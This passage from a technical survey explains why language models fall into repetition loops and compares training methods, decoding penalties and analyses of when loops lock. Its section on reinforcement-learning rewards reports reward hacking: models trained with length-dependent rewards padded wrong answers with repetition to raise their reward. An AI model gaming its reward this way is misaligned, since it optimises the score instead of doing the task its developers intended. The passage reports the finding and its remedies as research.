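If similar vectors caused the loops, this training should have reduced looping under any decoding rule. The researchers also tried contrastive search, a decoding rule that penalises candidates whose hidden states resemble earlier ones. The table shows the share of repeated 4-grams in text generated by the smallest GPT-2. In human text, the share was 0.3%.

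| Training | Greedy decoding | Contrastive search |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 62.1% | 32.4% |
| Token- and sequence-level unlikelihood | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| SimCTG | 60.2% | 0.3% |

Contrastive training alone made almost no difference to text produced by greedy decoding. It mainly made the decoding rule more effective, because that rule compares hidden states and works only if they differ.

Su and Collier, two researchers from the same project, weakened the explanation further in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022). They measured the similarity of hidden states in 38 models covering 16 languages. Only GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium had highly similar hidden states, and earlier studies of English models had relied on GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 Large has well-separated hidden states and still loops badly under greedy decoding. Looping therefore does not require high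 similarity, and reducing similarity does not stop loops. The near-parallel vectors that Gopalani and Hu found in the first steps of training may still explain repetition at that stage.

Jiang and colleagues (2022) apply the contrastive idea to logits instead. Their loss compares the logit $z$ of the true token with those of the last 60 tokens, leaving out any that match the true one:

$$\log\left(1+\sum_{c}e^{z_c-z_{\text{true}}}\right)$$

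Unlike unlikelihood, this term does not affect unrelated words such as "sofa". Repeated 4-grams in greedy text from the smallest GPT-2 fell from 50.9% to 0.8%, slightly below the 1.1% in human text. Perplexity on 512-token passages rose from 18.0 to 18.7, which fits the paper's description of the effect as minor. But on 50-token passages it rose from 26.0 to 64.0, so the model had apparently become much worse at predicting the beginning of a text.

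### Entering a loop and staying in it

Developers often prune a language model, removing part of the network to make it cheaper to run, and then fine-tune it to recover lost abilities. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, found that pruning also makes loops more common. They counted an output as looping if a single repeated n-gram made up at least 30% of it. With top-p sampling at 0.9, 5.9% of outputs looped for an unpruned Llama model, compared with 12.4% to 15.4% for pruned ones. With greedy decoding, the rate rose from 27% to about 63%.

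They distinguish the risk of entering a loop from the tendency to stay in it. Let $R$ be the probability that a text enters a loop at all, $\rho$ the highest probability of staying in it for one more step, and $\ell$ the number of steps needed before the text counts as looping. Their bound is

$$P(\text{looping output})\le R\,\rho^{\ell}$$

With $R=0.2$ and $\ell=60$, the bound is 11% if $\rho=0.99$ and 0.9% if $\rho=0.95$. Halving $R$ would only halve the bound, so a small decrease in $\rho$ can lower it more than a large decrease in $R$. However, the bound covers only the first entry into a loop, and a text that leaves a loop and returns to it has further chances to get stuck.

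Under top-p sampling, the chance of staying in the loop depends on which tokens the cut-off keeps. With $p=0.9$, if the loop's next token has probability 0.85 and the only other token kept has probability 0.08, the chance is $0.85/0.93\approx0.91$. Once the loop's token reaches 0.9, it is the only token kept, and sampling can't end the loop unless training lowers that probability below 0.9.

To test how fragile loops are at the start, the researchers changed the first two tokens of each loop, choosing from the model's top two candidates, and regenerated the rest. In the unpruned model, this reduced the looping rate from 27% to 11% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under sampling. The greedy result is more informative, because under sampling, regenerating from the same point might have avoided the loop even without the token changes.

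Their two training methods address the two risks:

- **FOCUS** changes distillation, in which the pruned model learns to match the probabilities of the original. If the original gives a token probability $q$, FOCUS multiplies that token's term in the loss by $q^{\beta}+(1-q)^{\gamma}$. The aim is to stop the pruned model from giving weight to tokens that the original considers unlikely, since these could start a loop. The paper describes this as emphasis on confident predictions, but with exponents above 1, very unlikely tokens also keep a weight near 1, and those in the middle lose weight.
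- **RePAIR** uses pairs of continuations that begin where a loop started. The negative one is the pruned model's loop, and the positive one is new text that the original model sampled from the same point. If $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ are their average losses per token, training minimises $\max(0,\,m+\ell^+-\ell^-)$, so the good continuation has to become more likely than the loop by a margin $m$. About 4,000 pairs were enough.

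### Older methods on newer models

Most of the large reductions described so far come from models of GPT-2's size with greedy decoding. Sampling leaves much less repetition to remove, since nucleus sampling from the ordinary model in the DITTO trial already gave 1.4% repeated 4-grams, compared with 1.1% in human text. Results for the same method also vary between research groups. In four papers, greedy text after combined unlikelihood training had between 5.8% and 14.4% repeated 4-grams. Jiang and colleagues (2022), who reported the highest figure, had to use a tenth of their usual learning rate to keep the method from producing large numbers of repeated tokens.

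Lee and colleagues tested the methods on newer models. They cut the width of three Llama models by 25%, fine-tuned them with each method and sampled with top-p 0.9. The table shows the share of outputs that looped.

| Training after pruning | Llama-3.1-8B, Wikipedia | Llama-2-13B, Wikipedia | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 7.3% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| With token-level unlikelihood | 5.4% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
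| With ScaleGrad | 7.8% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| With DITTO | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| With RePAIR | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| FOCUS | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| FOCUS with RePAIR | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The three older methods helped little or made looping slightly more common. DITTO combined with FOCUS did about as well as RePAIR on Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.5%. The test left out SimCTG, sequence-level unlikelihood and the contrastive loss on logits, although the last two had reduced greedy repetition far more than the methods it included.

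These results may not apply to unpruned models, since FOCUS and RePAIR both use the unpruned original as a guide and part of their benefit may come from repairing pruning damage. Reducing loops did not always improve the text. When a language model judged pairs of outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, FOCUS and ordinary distillation each won 40.1% of comparisons. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.1 with both new methods.

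RePAIR resembles direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. In a separate comparison without distillation, DPO lowered the share of repeated 4-grams from 9.7% to 6.5%, and RePAIR lowered it to 5.5%. DPO thus achieved most of RePAIR's reduction once the training pairs contained loops.

### Repetition in reinforcement-learning rewards

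In reinforcement learning, a model generates a complete answer and receives a reward for the whole text. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) was an early combination of this approach with unlikelihood training. Developers of reasoning models now use reinforcement learning widely, usually rewarding correct final answers. Such a reward doesn't depend on whether the model repeats itself before the final answer, and a reward for length can encourage repetition.

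*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes how this happens. With a reward of 1 for each correct answer, two models wrote longer and longer chains of thought until many hit the length limit and accuracy in training fell. The researchers then made the reward depend on length. A correct answer earned 2 points if it was very short and 1 if it was close to the limit of 14,336 tokens. Hitting the limit cost 10 points. A wrong answer of length $L$ earned

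$$-5\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

The reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 for a very short answer to almost 0 just below the limit. This was meant to make the model think longer about problems it could not yet solve. But a wrong answer gets −9.5 at 2,000 tokens and −0.6 at 12,000, whatever the extra tokens contain. A model that cannot solve the problem can therefore improve its reward most reliably by padding its answer, and the easiest way to do that is to repeat itself.

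After enough training, the model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, lengthened its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. Lower accuracy in training made the problem worse, because more answers fell under the rule for wrong ones. Unlike a greedy loop, this repetition has to end before the limit for a wrong answer to earn the highest reward.

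The remedy was a penalty of 0.05 points for every token in a 40-token sequence that had already occurred in the answer. The model then loses 50 points for a thousand repeated tokens, far more than it can gain by padding. The researchers also discounted the penalty, so that it mainly affected the tokens just before the repetition. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a penalty 100 tokens later counts for 37% of its value. With the penalty, the model wrote shorter answers and did better on the test problems. Discounting had mixed results. A factor of 0.999 raised accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 55.7% to 58.0%, but on AIME 2024 accuracy was highest without discounting, at 5.0% compared with 4.6%.

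*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that models exploit rewards for length. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, reports adding a penalty for repeated 3-grams after length rewards led the model to repeat phrases. Normal prose also repeats such short sequences, so the penalty applies only when the share of repeated 3-grams exceeds a threshold.

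Length rewards do not always have this effect. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a model trained on mathematics with rewards for format and length repeated itself heavily at first, mostly by repeating the command that puts a box around the final answer. The heavy repetition stopped after 15 training steps, and repetition stayed low.

The starting model may matter as much as the reward. *AdaThink-Med* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to adjust the length of its answers to medical questions. Without an n-gram penalty, the model filled its 1,024-token limit with loops and answered 13% of questions correctly. With the penalty, its answers averaged 64 tokens and 56% were correct. Qwen-2.5 models did not need the penalty.

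## Penalties and re-weighting during generation: how each works

Penalties and re-weighting leave the trained model unchanged and adjust its logits or probabilities at every step, just before the decoding rule picks a token. Training remedies take more computing time and need access to the model's weights. Most programs that run language models offer several penalty or re-weighting methods, usually as settings the user can change.

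The same example can illustrate many of these rules. A model is choosing among four tokens, A, B, C and D, with logits 5, 3, 1 and −1. The text so far contains A four times, D once, and neither B nor C. With no penalty, the probabilities are 0.865, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.002, so greedy decoding picks A for the fifth time.

### Penalising tokens that have already appeared

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) proposed the multiplicative penalty as a compromise between greedy decoding and sampling. If a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, a good model gives Canberra the highest probability but also gives some to Melbourne and Sydney. Sampling will therefore sometimes pick a wrong city. Greedy decoding picks Canberra, but it tends to loop in longer texts. They kept greedy decoding and divided the logit of every token already generated by a number $\theta$. A value of about 1.2 worked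 well for them, although they noted that the method needs a model whose probabilities are reliable.

Their formula has a flaw, because division lowers a positive logit but raises a negative one. With $\theta=1.3$, D would go from −1 to −0.77, so using D once would make it more likely. As Hollows (2026) recounts in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, a user reported this problem to Hugging Face in 2019. The company changed the rule in its widely used software library, and most other programs now use the same version. For a token that has already appeared, it is

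$$z'=\begin{cases} z/\theta & \text{if } z\ge 0\\ z\,\theta & \text{if } z<0\end{cases}$$

The presence and frequency penalties subtract from the logit instead. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, gives both in one formula. If the model has already generated token $v$ a total of $c_v$ times, its new logit is

$$z'_v=z_v-\alpha_{\text{presence}}\,\mathbf{1}[c_v>0]-\alpha_{\text{frequency}}\,c_v$$

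The presence penalty is the same whether a token has appeared once or fifty times, while the frequency penalty grows with each appearance. The table shows the example's new logits, with the new probabilities in brackets.

| Token | Times used | No penalty | Multiplicative, 1.3 | Presence, 1.0 | Frequency, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 (0.865) | 3.85 (0.670) | 4 (0.704) | 3 (0.466) |
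| B | 0 | 3 (0.117) | 3 (0.287) | 3 (0.259) | 3 (0.466) |
| C | 0 | 1 (0.016) | 1 (0.039) | 1 (0.035) | 1 (0.063) |
| D | 1 | −1 (0.002) | −1.3 (0.004) | −2 (0.002) | −1.5 (0.005) |

Greedy decoding still picks A under the multiplicative and presence penalties. Under the frequency penalty, A and B are tied, and one more use of A would lower its logit to 2.5. D's probability rises under two of the three penalties even though its logit falls, because A's logit falls much more.

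OpenAI recommends coefficients between 0.1 and 1 to reduce repetition somewhat. Values up to 2 suppress it strongly but can noticeably degrade the text, and negative values encourage repetition. Weidmann and colleagues tuned the multiplicative penalty for a comparison by searching values between 1.02 and 1.30.

All three rules ignore the context of the tokens they count, so they also lower the scores of words and punctuation that any text needs to repeat. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) describes how this leads to different failures. The multiplicative penalty doesn't grow as a loop continues, so a mild setting may never end the loop, while a strong setting can make the model avoid spaces and full stops.

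The frequency penalty does grow with each repetition, but it isn't adjusted for the text's length. If commas make up 4% of a 10,000-token chain of thought, a frequency penalty of 0.3 lowers the comma's logit by 120 by the end, which effectively bans it. Ginart and colleagues show that QwQ-32B at temperature 0 repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then moved on to another and repeated that. Similarly, if the model's own logits never changed in the worked example, greedy decoding would alternate between A and B until the penalty had lowered both their logits to 1, and then it would start choosing C as well.

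Some developers exempt common tokens from the penalty. *Repetition Penalty Whitelist*, a page from the story-writing service NovelAI, lists the comma, the line break, the digits, "the" and many forms of "have" and "be". A separate penalty still applies to these tokens when they are part of a repeated phrase.

### The look-back window

Many programs penalise only tokens that appear in the look-back window, a fixed number of the most recent tokens. In llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, the default window is 64 tokens, as Chen and Wang report. A window prevents the frequency penalty from building up over a long text, but it also limits the penalty's effect on loops.

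Suppose a model keeps repeating a 20-token sentence that contains the word "crater" once. A 64-token window holds at most four occurrences of "crater", so a frequency penalty of 0.5 lowers its logit by at most 2. If the penalty counted the whole text, the reduction would be 10 after twenty copies. If the model instead repeats a 100-token paragraph containing "crater" once, the previous occurrence is always outside the window when the next one is due, so the penalty doesn't lower the word's logit at all.

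In *Gemma4*, a thread on Google's developer forum about loops in the model's reasoning, one user reported good results from a multiplicative penalty of 1.08 and a window of 4,096 tokens. The user changed both settings together, so the report doesn't show which one helped. According to llama.cpp's documentation, a window of −1 covers the whole context, but Hollows found that llama.cpp treated −1 as 0 and disabled the penalty without warning.

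OpenAI's formula counts only tokens that the model has generated, whereas some of the rules described below also search the prompt.

### Why the multiplicative penalty depends on an arbitrary zero

Adding the same number $c$ to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, because it multiplies every exponential in the softmax, and their sum, by $e^c$, which cancels. Training therefore doesn't fix where zero lies among the logits. However, Hollows points out that the multiplicative penalty's effect depends on where zero lies, because it depends on each logit's sign and size.

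Adding 5 to every logit in the example gives 10, 8, 6 and 4 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Before the shift, the multiplicative penalty of 1.3 lowered A from 5 to 3.85, still above B's 3, so greedy decoding kept A. After the shift, it lowers A from 10 to 7.69, below B's 8, so greedy decoding switches to B. Subtracting 5 instead makes A's logit 0, which multiplying or dividing doesn't change, so A gets no penalty even though it has been used four times.

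For a used token with a positive logit $z$ that leads an unused rival by a gap $g$, the penalty changes the greedy choice when

$$g<z\left(1-\frac1\theta\right)$$

In the example, A leads B by 2, so A loses its lead only if its logit is above 8.67. The presence and frequency penalties don't have this problem. A presence penalty of 1 reduces A's lead from 2 to 1 wherever the logits' zero point lies.

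Hollows measured the effect by running five models twice each, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. Each model continued 200 openings from Wikipedia text for 200 tokens under greedy decoding, giving 40,000 positions to compare per model. Without a penalty, the two runs were identical. With the multiplicative penalty at 1.3, they differed at 58% of positions in the smallest GPT-2 and at 92% to 96% in the other four models. With a presence penalty of 1, the two runs were again identical.

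These percentages overstate how often the shift changes an individual choice. Once two greedy texts diverge, almost every later position differs, as it would between any two texts. In four of the models, the first difference typically came within the first ten tokens. In the smallest GPT-2, it typically came at about the 62nd token, and 20 of the 200 continuations never diverged.

A released model's logits have a fixed zero point, which users normally don't shift, so a given penalty behaves consistently on that model. However, the same setting can behave differently on another model. Hollows found that 17% of the used tokens had positive logits in the smallest GPT-2, compared with 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so the penalty mostly multiplies logits in GPT-2 and mostly divides them in Qwen. A recommended value such as 1.1, the default in the program Ollama, therefore has a different strength on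 each model.

### Penalising log-probabilities instead

The proposed fix applies the penalty to the logarithms of the probabilities, which stay the same when all the logits shift by the same amount. These logarithms are never positive, so the rule always multiplies them by $\theta$, and a used token's probability $p$ becomes $p^\theta$ before rescaling. Hugging Face's library has done this in beam search since at least 2020 but still uses raw logits for greedy decoding and sampling, so the same penalty setting has different effects depending on the decoding method. In Hollows's tests, shifting the logits no longer changed any tokens after the fix.

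The corrected penalty is much weaker on tokens that the model strongly prefers. In the example, with $\theta=1.3$, A's probability falls only from 0.865 to 0.861, because raising a number close to 1 to a power barely changes it. For an unused runner-up to overtake the top token, the setting must satisfy

$$\theta>\frac{\ln p_{\text{runner-up}}}{\ln p_{\text{top}}}$$

For A and B, this is 14.8. If A had a probability of 0.99 and B had 0.005, it would be over 500. Self-reinforcement creates this situation in a loop.

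Hollows searched for settings of the corrected penalty, up to 10, that would reduce repetition as much as the ordinary penalty does. With the ordinary penalty at 1.1, six of seven models had a matching setting, but these ranged from 1.74 to 6.63, so the corrected penalty also needs tuning for each model. Four of the seven had no match at 1.15, and six had none at 1.3. The strong settings that the corrected penalty could not match include the one at which Hollows measured severe damage to JSON. For strong suppression, Hollows recommends subtractive penalties, which can lower even a near-certain token's score by a fixed amount.

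### Banning repeated n-grams

An older rule applies to sequences instead of single tokens. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, noticed that human-written summaries of news articles almost never repeat a three-word sequence, or trigram. They therefore set a token's probability to zero during beam search if it would complete a trigram already in the summary. After "the cat sat on the cat", for example, the rule forbids "sat".

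In the worked example, this rule does not depend on how many times A has occurred. If A would complete a repeated trigram, its probability falls to zero, and the probabilities of B, C and D rise to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Otherwise, all four probabilities stay the same.

The ban suited summaries that averaged about 50 tokens, but it is riskier in longer texts. Under a trigram ban, a three-token name can appear only once, and a table cannot reuse its headings. Programs let users choose the length $n$, and Weidmann and colleagues considered values of 4, 5, 6 and 8. A larger $n$ leaves more names and set phrases intact, but it also allows more repetition with small variations. With a 4-gram ban, a model can keep repeating a sentence frame if it changes at least one word in every four.

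### DRY: penalising continuations more as they grow longer

A trigram ban allows any match of one token and forbids any continuation of a match of two. DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", replaces this sudden ban with a penalty that grows with the match. Weidmann proposed it in 2024 for text-generation-webui, an interface for running open models, and other programs later adopted it. At each step, it works as follows:

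1. Find every earlier place in the context, including the prompt, where the latest token also occurred.
2. From each of these places, compare the preceding tokens with the end of the current text, moving backwards until they differ. The number of matching tokens is the length of the match.
3. Look at the token that came right after each match. If the model generated it now, it would extend the repetition by one token. If the same token followed several matches, use the longest.
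4. Subtract a penalty from that token's logit if the match is long enough.

If the longest match for token $v$ has length $n$, the new logit is

$$z'_v=z_v-\lambda\,\beta^{\,n-L}\qquad\text{for } n\ge L$$

The usual settings are a multiplier $\lambda$ of 0.8, a base $\beta$ of 1.75 and an allowed length $L$ of 2. A one-token match then has no penalty, and each further token multiplies the penalty by 1.75.

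| Length of the match | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.45 | 4.29 | 7.50 | 70.4 |

After "the cat sat on the cat", the last two words match the first two, so "sat" loses 0.8. If the model continues the repetition anyway, "on" loses 1.4, "the" loses 2.45, and "cat", which would follow a five-word match, loses 4.29.

In the example with four tokens, suppose A would extend a match of three tokens. Its logit falls from 5 to 3.6 and its probability to 0.61, so it stays ahead of B. With a match of five, its logit falls to 0.71 and its probability to 0.08, and greedy decoding picks B. D has also appeared earlier, but it wouldn't extend a match, so its logit stays at −1 in both cases. If A didn't extend a match either, DRY would leave all four logits unchanged, even though A has occurred four times.

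Some text has to repeat long sequences. In a script, the same sequence recurs on every other line: a line break, the speaker's name, a colon and a quotation mark. DRY therefore has a list of sequence breakers, which by default are the line break, the colon, the quotation mark and the asterisk. The backward comparison stops when it reaches one, and DRY never penalizes the breakers themselves. In llama.cpp, any token whose text includes one of these characters counts as a breaker, so which tokens are breakers depends on the model's vocabulary.

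Breakers also limit the penalty in loops made of short lines or fields, because the match restarts after each breaker. Chen and Wang call this DRY's blind spot and propose an extra term that counts how often the same continuation has occurred. DRY also doesn't catch rephrased repetition, because a single changed token ends the match.

The code change *llama : add DRY sampler* sets the default multiplier to 0, so DRY is off in llama.cpp until the user raises the multiplier. Once on, DRY searches the whole context by default, rather than the 64-token window that limits the ordinary penalties.

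### The LZ penalty: measuring repetition by compression

Ginart and colleagues base their penalty on Lempel-Ziv compression, the method behind file formats such as gzip. It shortens a text by replacing a repeated passage with a pointer to its earlier occurrence. In the version they use, a pointer to $l$ tokens that begin $d$ tokens back takes $\log_2 l+\log_2 d+1$ bits. A token with no earlier occurrence takes $\log_2|V|+1$ bits, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size.

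For each candidate, the method works out how much longer the compressed text would become if that candidate came next. It then adds this length, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the candidate's logit. After removing amounts that are the same for every candidate, the length is

$$\Delta(v)=\begin{cases}\log_2|V| & \text{if } v \text{ is not in the window}\\[2pt] \log_2\delta & \text{if } v \text{ occurred } \delta \text{ tokens back but extends no longer match}\\[2pt] \log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{d-l-1}{l\,d}\right)-1 & \text{if } v \text{ extends a match of length } l \text{ at distance } d\end{cases}$$

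The method gives new tokens a bonus and gives almost none to tokens that continue a repetition. This amounts to dividing the model's probabilities by a small power of the probabilities implied by the compressor. Ginart and colleagues describe this as sampling from the information that remains after removing the easily compressible part.

They used a strength of 0.15, a window of 512 tokens and a buffer of the 32 latest tokens, in which the method looks for a match. They had also tried strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and found 0.1 sometimes too low and 0.2 sometimes too high. They chose the window and buffer sizes by intuition.

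Suppose the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, A would extend a five-token match 40 tokens back, and D last occurred 100 tokens ago. B and C, which are new, each gain $0.15\times17\approx2.54$. D gains 1.00, and A loses 0.12. The new logits are 4.88 for A, 5.54 for B, 3.54 for C and 0.00 for D, so greedy decoding switches to B.

In the formula, match length has only a small effect on the penalty, although Ginart and colleagues write that the penalty grows quickly with it. As the match grows from 1 token to 32, $\Delta$ falls from about 0 to about −1, which changes the logit by only 0.15. Whether the candidate extends a match at all, and how new the competing tokens are, matter much more. The largest possible difference between two candidates is about 18 bits, or 2.7 logits at this strength. A loop's next token therefore remains the most likely if its logit before the penalty exceeds every alternative's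 by more than that, however long the loop has lasted.

Even so, Ginart and colleagues report that two reasoning models almost never looped with this penalty, including under greedy decoding. If the formula limits the penalty's effect on an established loop, the penalty probably works mainly by steering the model away from repetition while the repeated token is still only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

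An earlier use of a token counts for less the further back it is, and stops counting after 512 tokens, so the penalty on common words does not keep growing in a long chain of thought. The method still does not distinguish wanted repetition from unwanted, and Ginart and colleagues expect it to do worse on a request to repeat the letter "a" 100 times. They designed it for ordinary language and suggest that images or sound may need a different compressor.

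### Inverse probability weighting

Truncation sampling removes the tail of the distribution, where candidates are unlikely. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) argue in *Improving Diversity of Neural Text Generation via Inverse Probability Weighting* that loops come from the head, where a few candidates have high probability. They had the smallest GPT-2 continue "She walks in beauty" 5,000 times with top-p sampling. In the outputs that looped, the repeated words were already among the most likely candidates at the start.

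Their method reverses the order of the candidates in the head:

1. Remove unlikely tokens with top-k and top-p, and rescale the rest.
2. Find the quartiles of the remaining probabilities: $Q_1$, which a quarter of them fall below, and $Q_3$, which a quarter of them exceed. The head consists of all tokens with a probability of at least $Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)$, a common rule for finding outliers.
3. Remove tokens with less than a hundredth of the top token's probability. If this would leave only tokens in the top quarter, keep that whole quarter instead.
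4. Share the head's total probability among its members in proportion to the inverse of their original probabilities.

For a token $v$ in the head $H$, the new probability is

$$p'(v)=\left(\sum_{u\in H}p(u)\right)\frac{1/p(v)}{\sum_{u\in H}1/p(u)}$$

Suppose the head contains three tokens with probabilities 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and forty other tokens have between 0.005 and 0.015 each. The inverses of the head probabilities are 3.33, 5 and 10. Dividing the head's total probability of 0.60 in these proportions gives 0.11, 0.16 and 0.33, so the least likely of the three tokens becomes the most likely. The forty other tokens keep their probabilities. A high temperature would bring the three head probabilities closer together but could not reverse their order.

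This method doesn't help in the example with A, B, C and D. A's probability of 0.865 is so far above the others that the head can contain only A, and a token alone in the head keeps its probability. Zhang and colleagues designed the method this way because reversing a sharply peaked distribution would replace the one sensible word with a poor one. But the distribution is also sharply peaked when a loop is well under way, so the method can make entering a loop less likely but cannot break an established one.

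It also ignores which tokens have already appeared, so a used word becomes more probable if it is the least likely member of the head. The method depends on careful truncation, because any unsuitable word that enters the head gets the largest share of the probability. Zhang and colleagues warn that the results become destructive when the top-p threshold is above 0.9, a range in which ordinary top-p sampling often works well.

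### Contrastive search

Contrastive search, the decoding rule that Su and colleagues introduced together with contrastive training, compares hidden states instead of tokens. It takes the $k$ most probable candidates and picks the one with the highest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\,p(v)-\alpha\,\max_{j}\,s(h_v,h_j)$$

Here $h_v$ is the hidden state the model would have if it generated $v$, $h_j$ is the hidden state of an earlier token, and $s$ is cosine similarity. The first term favors probable tokens, and the second penalizes tokens whose hidden states resemble that of any earlier token. With $\alpha=0$, the rule is greedy decoding. The model must process each candidate to compute $h_v$, which adds computation at every step. Su and colleagues typically set $k$ between 3 and 10, and used $k=8$ and $\alpha=0.6$ for Wikipedia text.

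Suppose $k=3$, so the candidates are A, B and C, and their highest similarities to earlier tokens are 0.95, 0.40 and 0.45. The scores are then:

- A: $0.4\times0.865-0.6\times0.95=-0.22$
- B: $0.4\times0.117-0.6\times0.40=-0.19$
- C: $0.4\times0.016-0.6\times0.45=-0.26$

The rule picks B. With these settings, a candidate with a probability of 1 loses to one with a probability near 0 if the second is at least 0.67 less similar to the earlier text. Only the limit of $k$ candidates guards against an implausible choice, but when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token, the other candidates may all be poor.

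The calculation also explains why contrastive search worked badly on the smallest GPT-2 without special training. If all similarities lie between 0.95 and 1, the second term can differ by at most 0.03 between candidates, while the first differs by 0.30 between A and B. The rule then picks A, as greedy decoding does. Su and Collier found that such high similarities are rare, so most models should not need contrastive training for the rule to have an effect.

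### Diverse beam search

Diverse beam search addresses similarity between candidate outputs rather than repetition within one. Ordinary beam search often returns candidates that differ by only a word or two. Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, changed the search objective to reward differences between candidates as well as probability. The method divides the candidates into groups of equal size, and a strength setting controls how much the groups must differ (*Diverse Beam Search for Increased Novelty in Abstractive Summarization*, 2018). With more diversity, the summaries in the 2018 paper copied less from the source article.

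This reduces similarity across outputs, which Self-BLEU measures. The search compares candidates with each other but has no term for repetition within a candidate. In the list of a song's languages that ended in "Portuguese", one group could keep repeating "Portuguese" while another kept repeating "Spanish", and the search would reward them for being different.

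## Proofs and measurements of when a loop can end

A penalty can lower the score of a loop's next token without stopping the repetition. Chen and Wang worked out which settings allow a model to leave a loop. They assume the loop has already started and do not examine how it began.

### The chance of another copy

Even with random sampling, a loop that continues always produces the same text. After five copies of a sentence, for example, the context is always the opening followed by those five copies. The probability of each further loop token is therefore fixed, and researchers can compute it by giving the model the repeated text, without waiting for a loop to occur.

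Let $q_{n,l}$ be the probability, after any penalty and truncation, that the model generates the $l$-th token of the loop's unit when $n$ copies are complete. For a unit of $L$ tokens, the chance of completing one more copy is

$$Q_n=\prod_{l=1}^{L}q_{n,l}$$

and the chance of at least $m$ more copies after the first $k$ is

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more})=Q_k\,Q_{k+1}\cdots Q_{k+m-1}$$

If $Q_n$ is always 0.99, the model produces $0.99/0.01=99$ more copies on average, and the chance of at least 100 more is $0.99^{100}\approx37\%$.

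In real loops, self-reinforcement raises $Q_n$ with each copy. Suppose the chance of leaving the loop starts at 1% and halves with every copy. These chances add up to 2%, so the loop has about a 98% chance of never ending, even though the model could leave at any step. In general, if leaving is never certain, a loop has some chance of lasting forever only if the chances of leaving at each copy have a finite sum.

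### When truncation removes the exit

A loop is locked when the decoding rule allows only the loop's next token. Whether this happens depends on that token's probability, $q$, and the probability of the most probable other token, $\tilde q$. The last column shows the result of each rule when $q = 0.85$ and $\tilde q = 0.08$.

| Decoding rule | Locks when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | Never | Open |
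| Top-p, with $p$ above 0.5 | $q\ge p$ | Open at $p=0.9$ |
| Min-p, with fraction $\beta$ | $\tilde q<\beta q$ | Locked at $\beta=0.1$ |
| Greedy decoding | $q>\tilde q$ | Locked |

Top-p sampling keeps only the loop's next token if that token's probability alone reaches $p$, so the loop can't end at that position. Pure sampling can always leave a loop because the softmax gives every token some probability, although in one model the chance of leaving at a single position fell to about 2 in ten trillion.

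Lee and colleagues define escape mass as the total probability of the tokens that survive truncation and lead out of the loop. A position is locked when its escape mass is zero. The loop is completely locked only if every position in its repeated unit is locked, because generation can leave the loop at any open position.

Lowering the temperature can make locks easier to reach. If the program applies a temperature $\tau$ of 1 or less before top-p, as Hugging Face's library does by default, a position locks whenever

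$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\ge\tau\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p=0.9$ and $\tau=0.7$, a token needs a probability of only 0.823, instead of 0.9, to lock a position. The threshold is even lower if many unlikely tokens share the remaining probability, because a low temperature shrinks the probabilities of the least likely tokens most. llama.cpp truncates before applying temperature by default, so temperature does not affect which positions lock there.

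### Eleven models and up to 200 copies

Chen and Wang tested eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated English and Chinese Wikipedia sentences, along with hand-written lines of dialogue, lists and code, up to 200 times. They used each model's probabilities to compute what each decoding rule would do at every position. They counted a repeated text as locked if every position in its last ten copies was locked.

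With top-p at 0.9, 71% to 100% of each model's 150 units locked. With min-p at 0.1, the range was 85% to 100%, and with pure sampling no unit locked. Applying a temperature of 0.7 before top-p raised the lowest share from 71% to 89%.

The typical token's probability passed 0.9 after one copy, but a sentence locks only when its least predictable token also passes 0.9. Half the sentences had locked after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model.

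These percentages describe behavior deep inside a loop and don't measure how often models get there. The copies were also planted, and Mahaut and Franzon found that planted and natural loops rely on partly different attention heads. A natural loop may lock sooner, because its text was already likely before the first repeat.

### Long loops without a lock

A loop can run to the length limit even if it never locks. Chen and Wang had two models each write 360 structured outputs, such as JSON, tables and logs, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. The table shows how many outputs looped until they reached the limit.

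| Sampling | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings, with truncation | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

No lock is possible in the last two rows. Removing truncation at a temperature of 0.6 prevented only a few of these loops, while raising the temperature to 1 prevented many more. So in most of these loops, the model gave the repeated text a high enough probability to sustain the loop without truncation. After 200 planted copies, the median chance of leaving the loop during the next copy, at temperature 1, was about 10% in Llama-3.2-3B but 0.016% in Qwen3-8B. At Qwen3-8B's rate, a loop would last for about another 6,000 copies.

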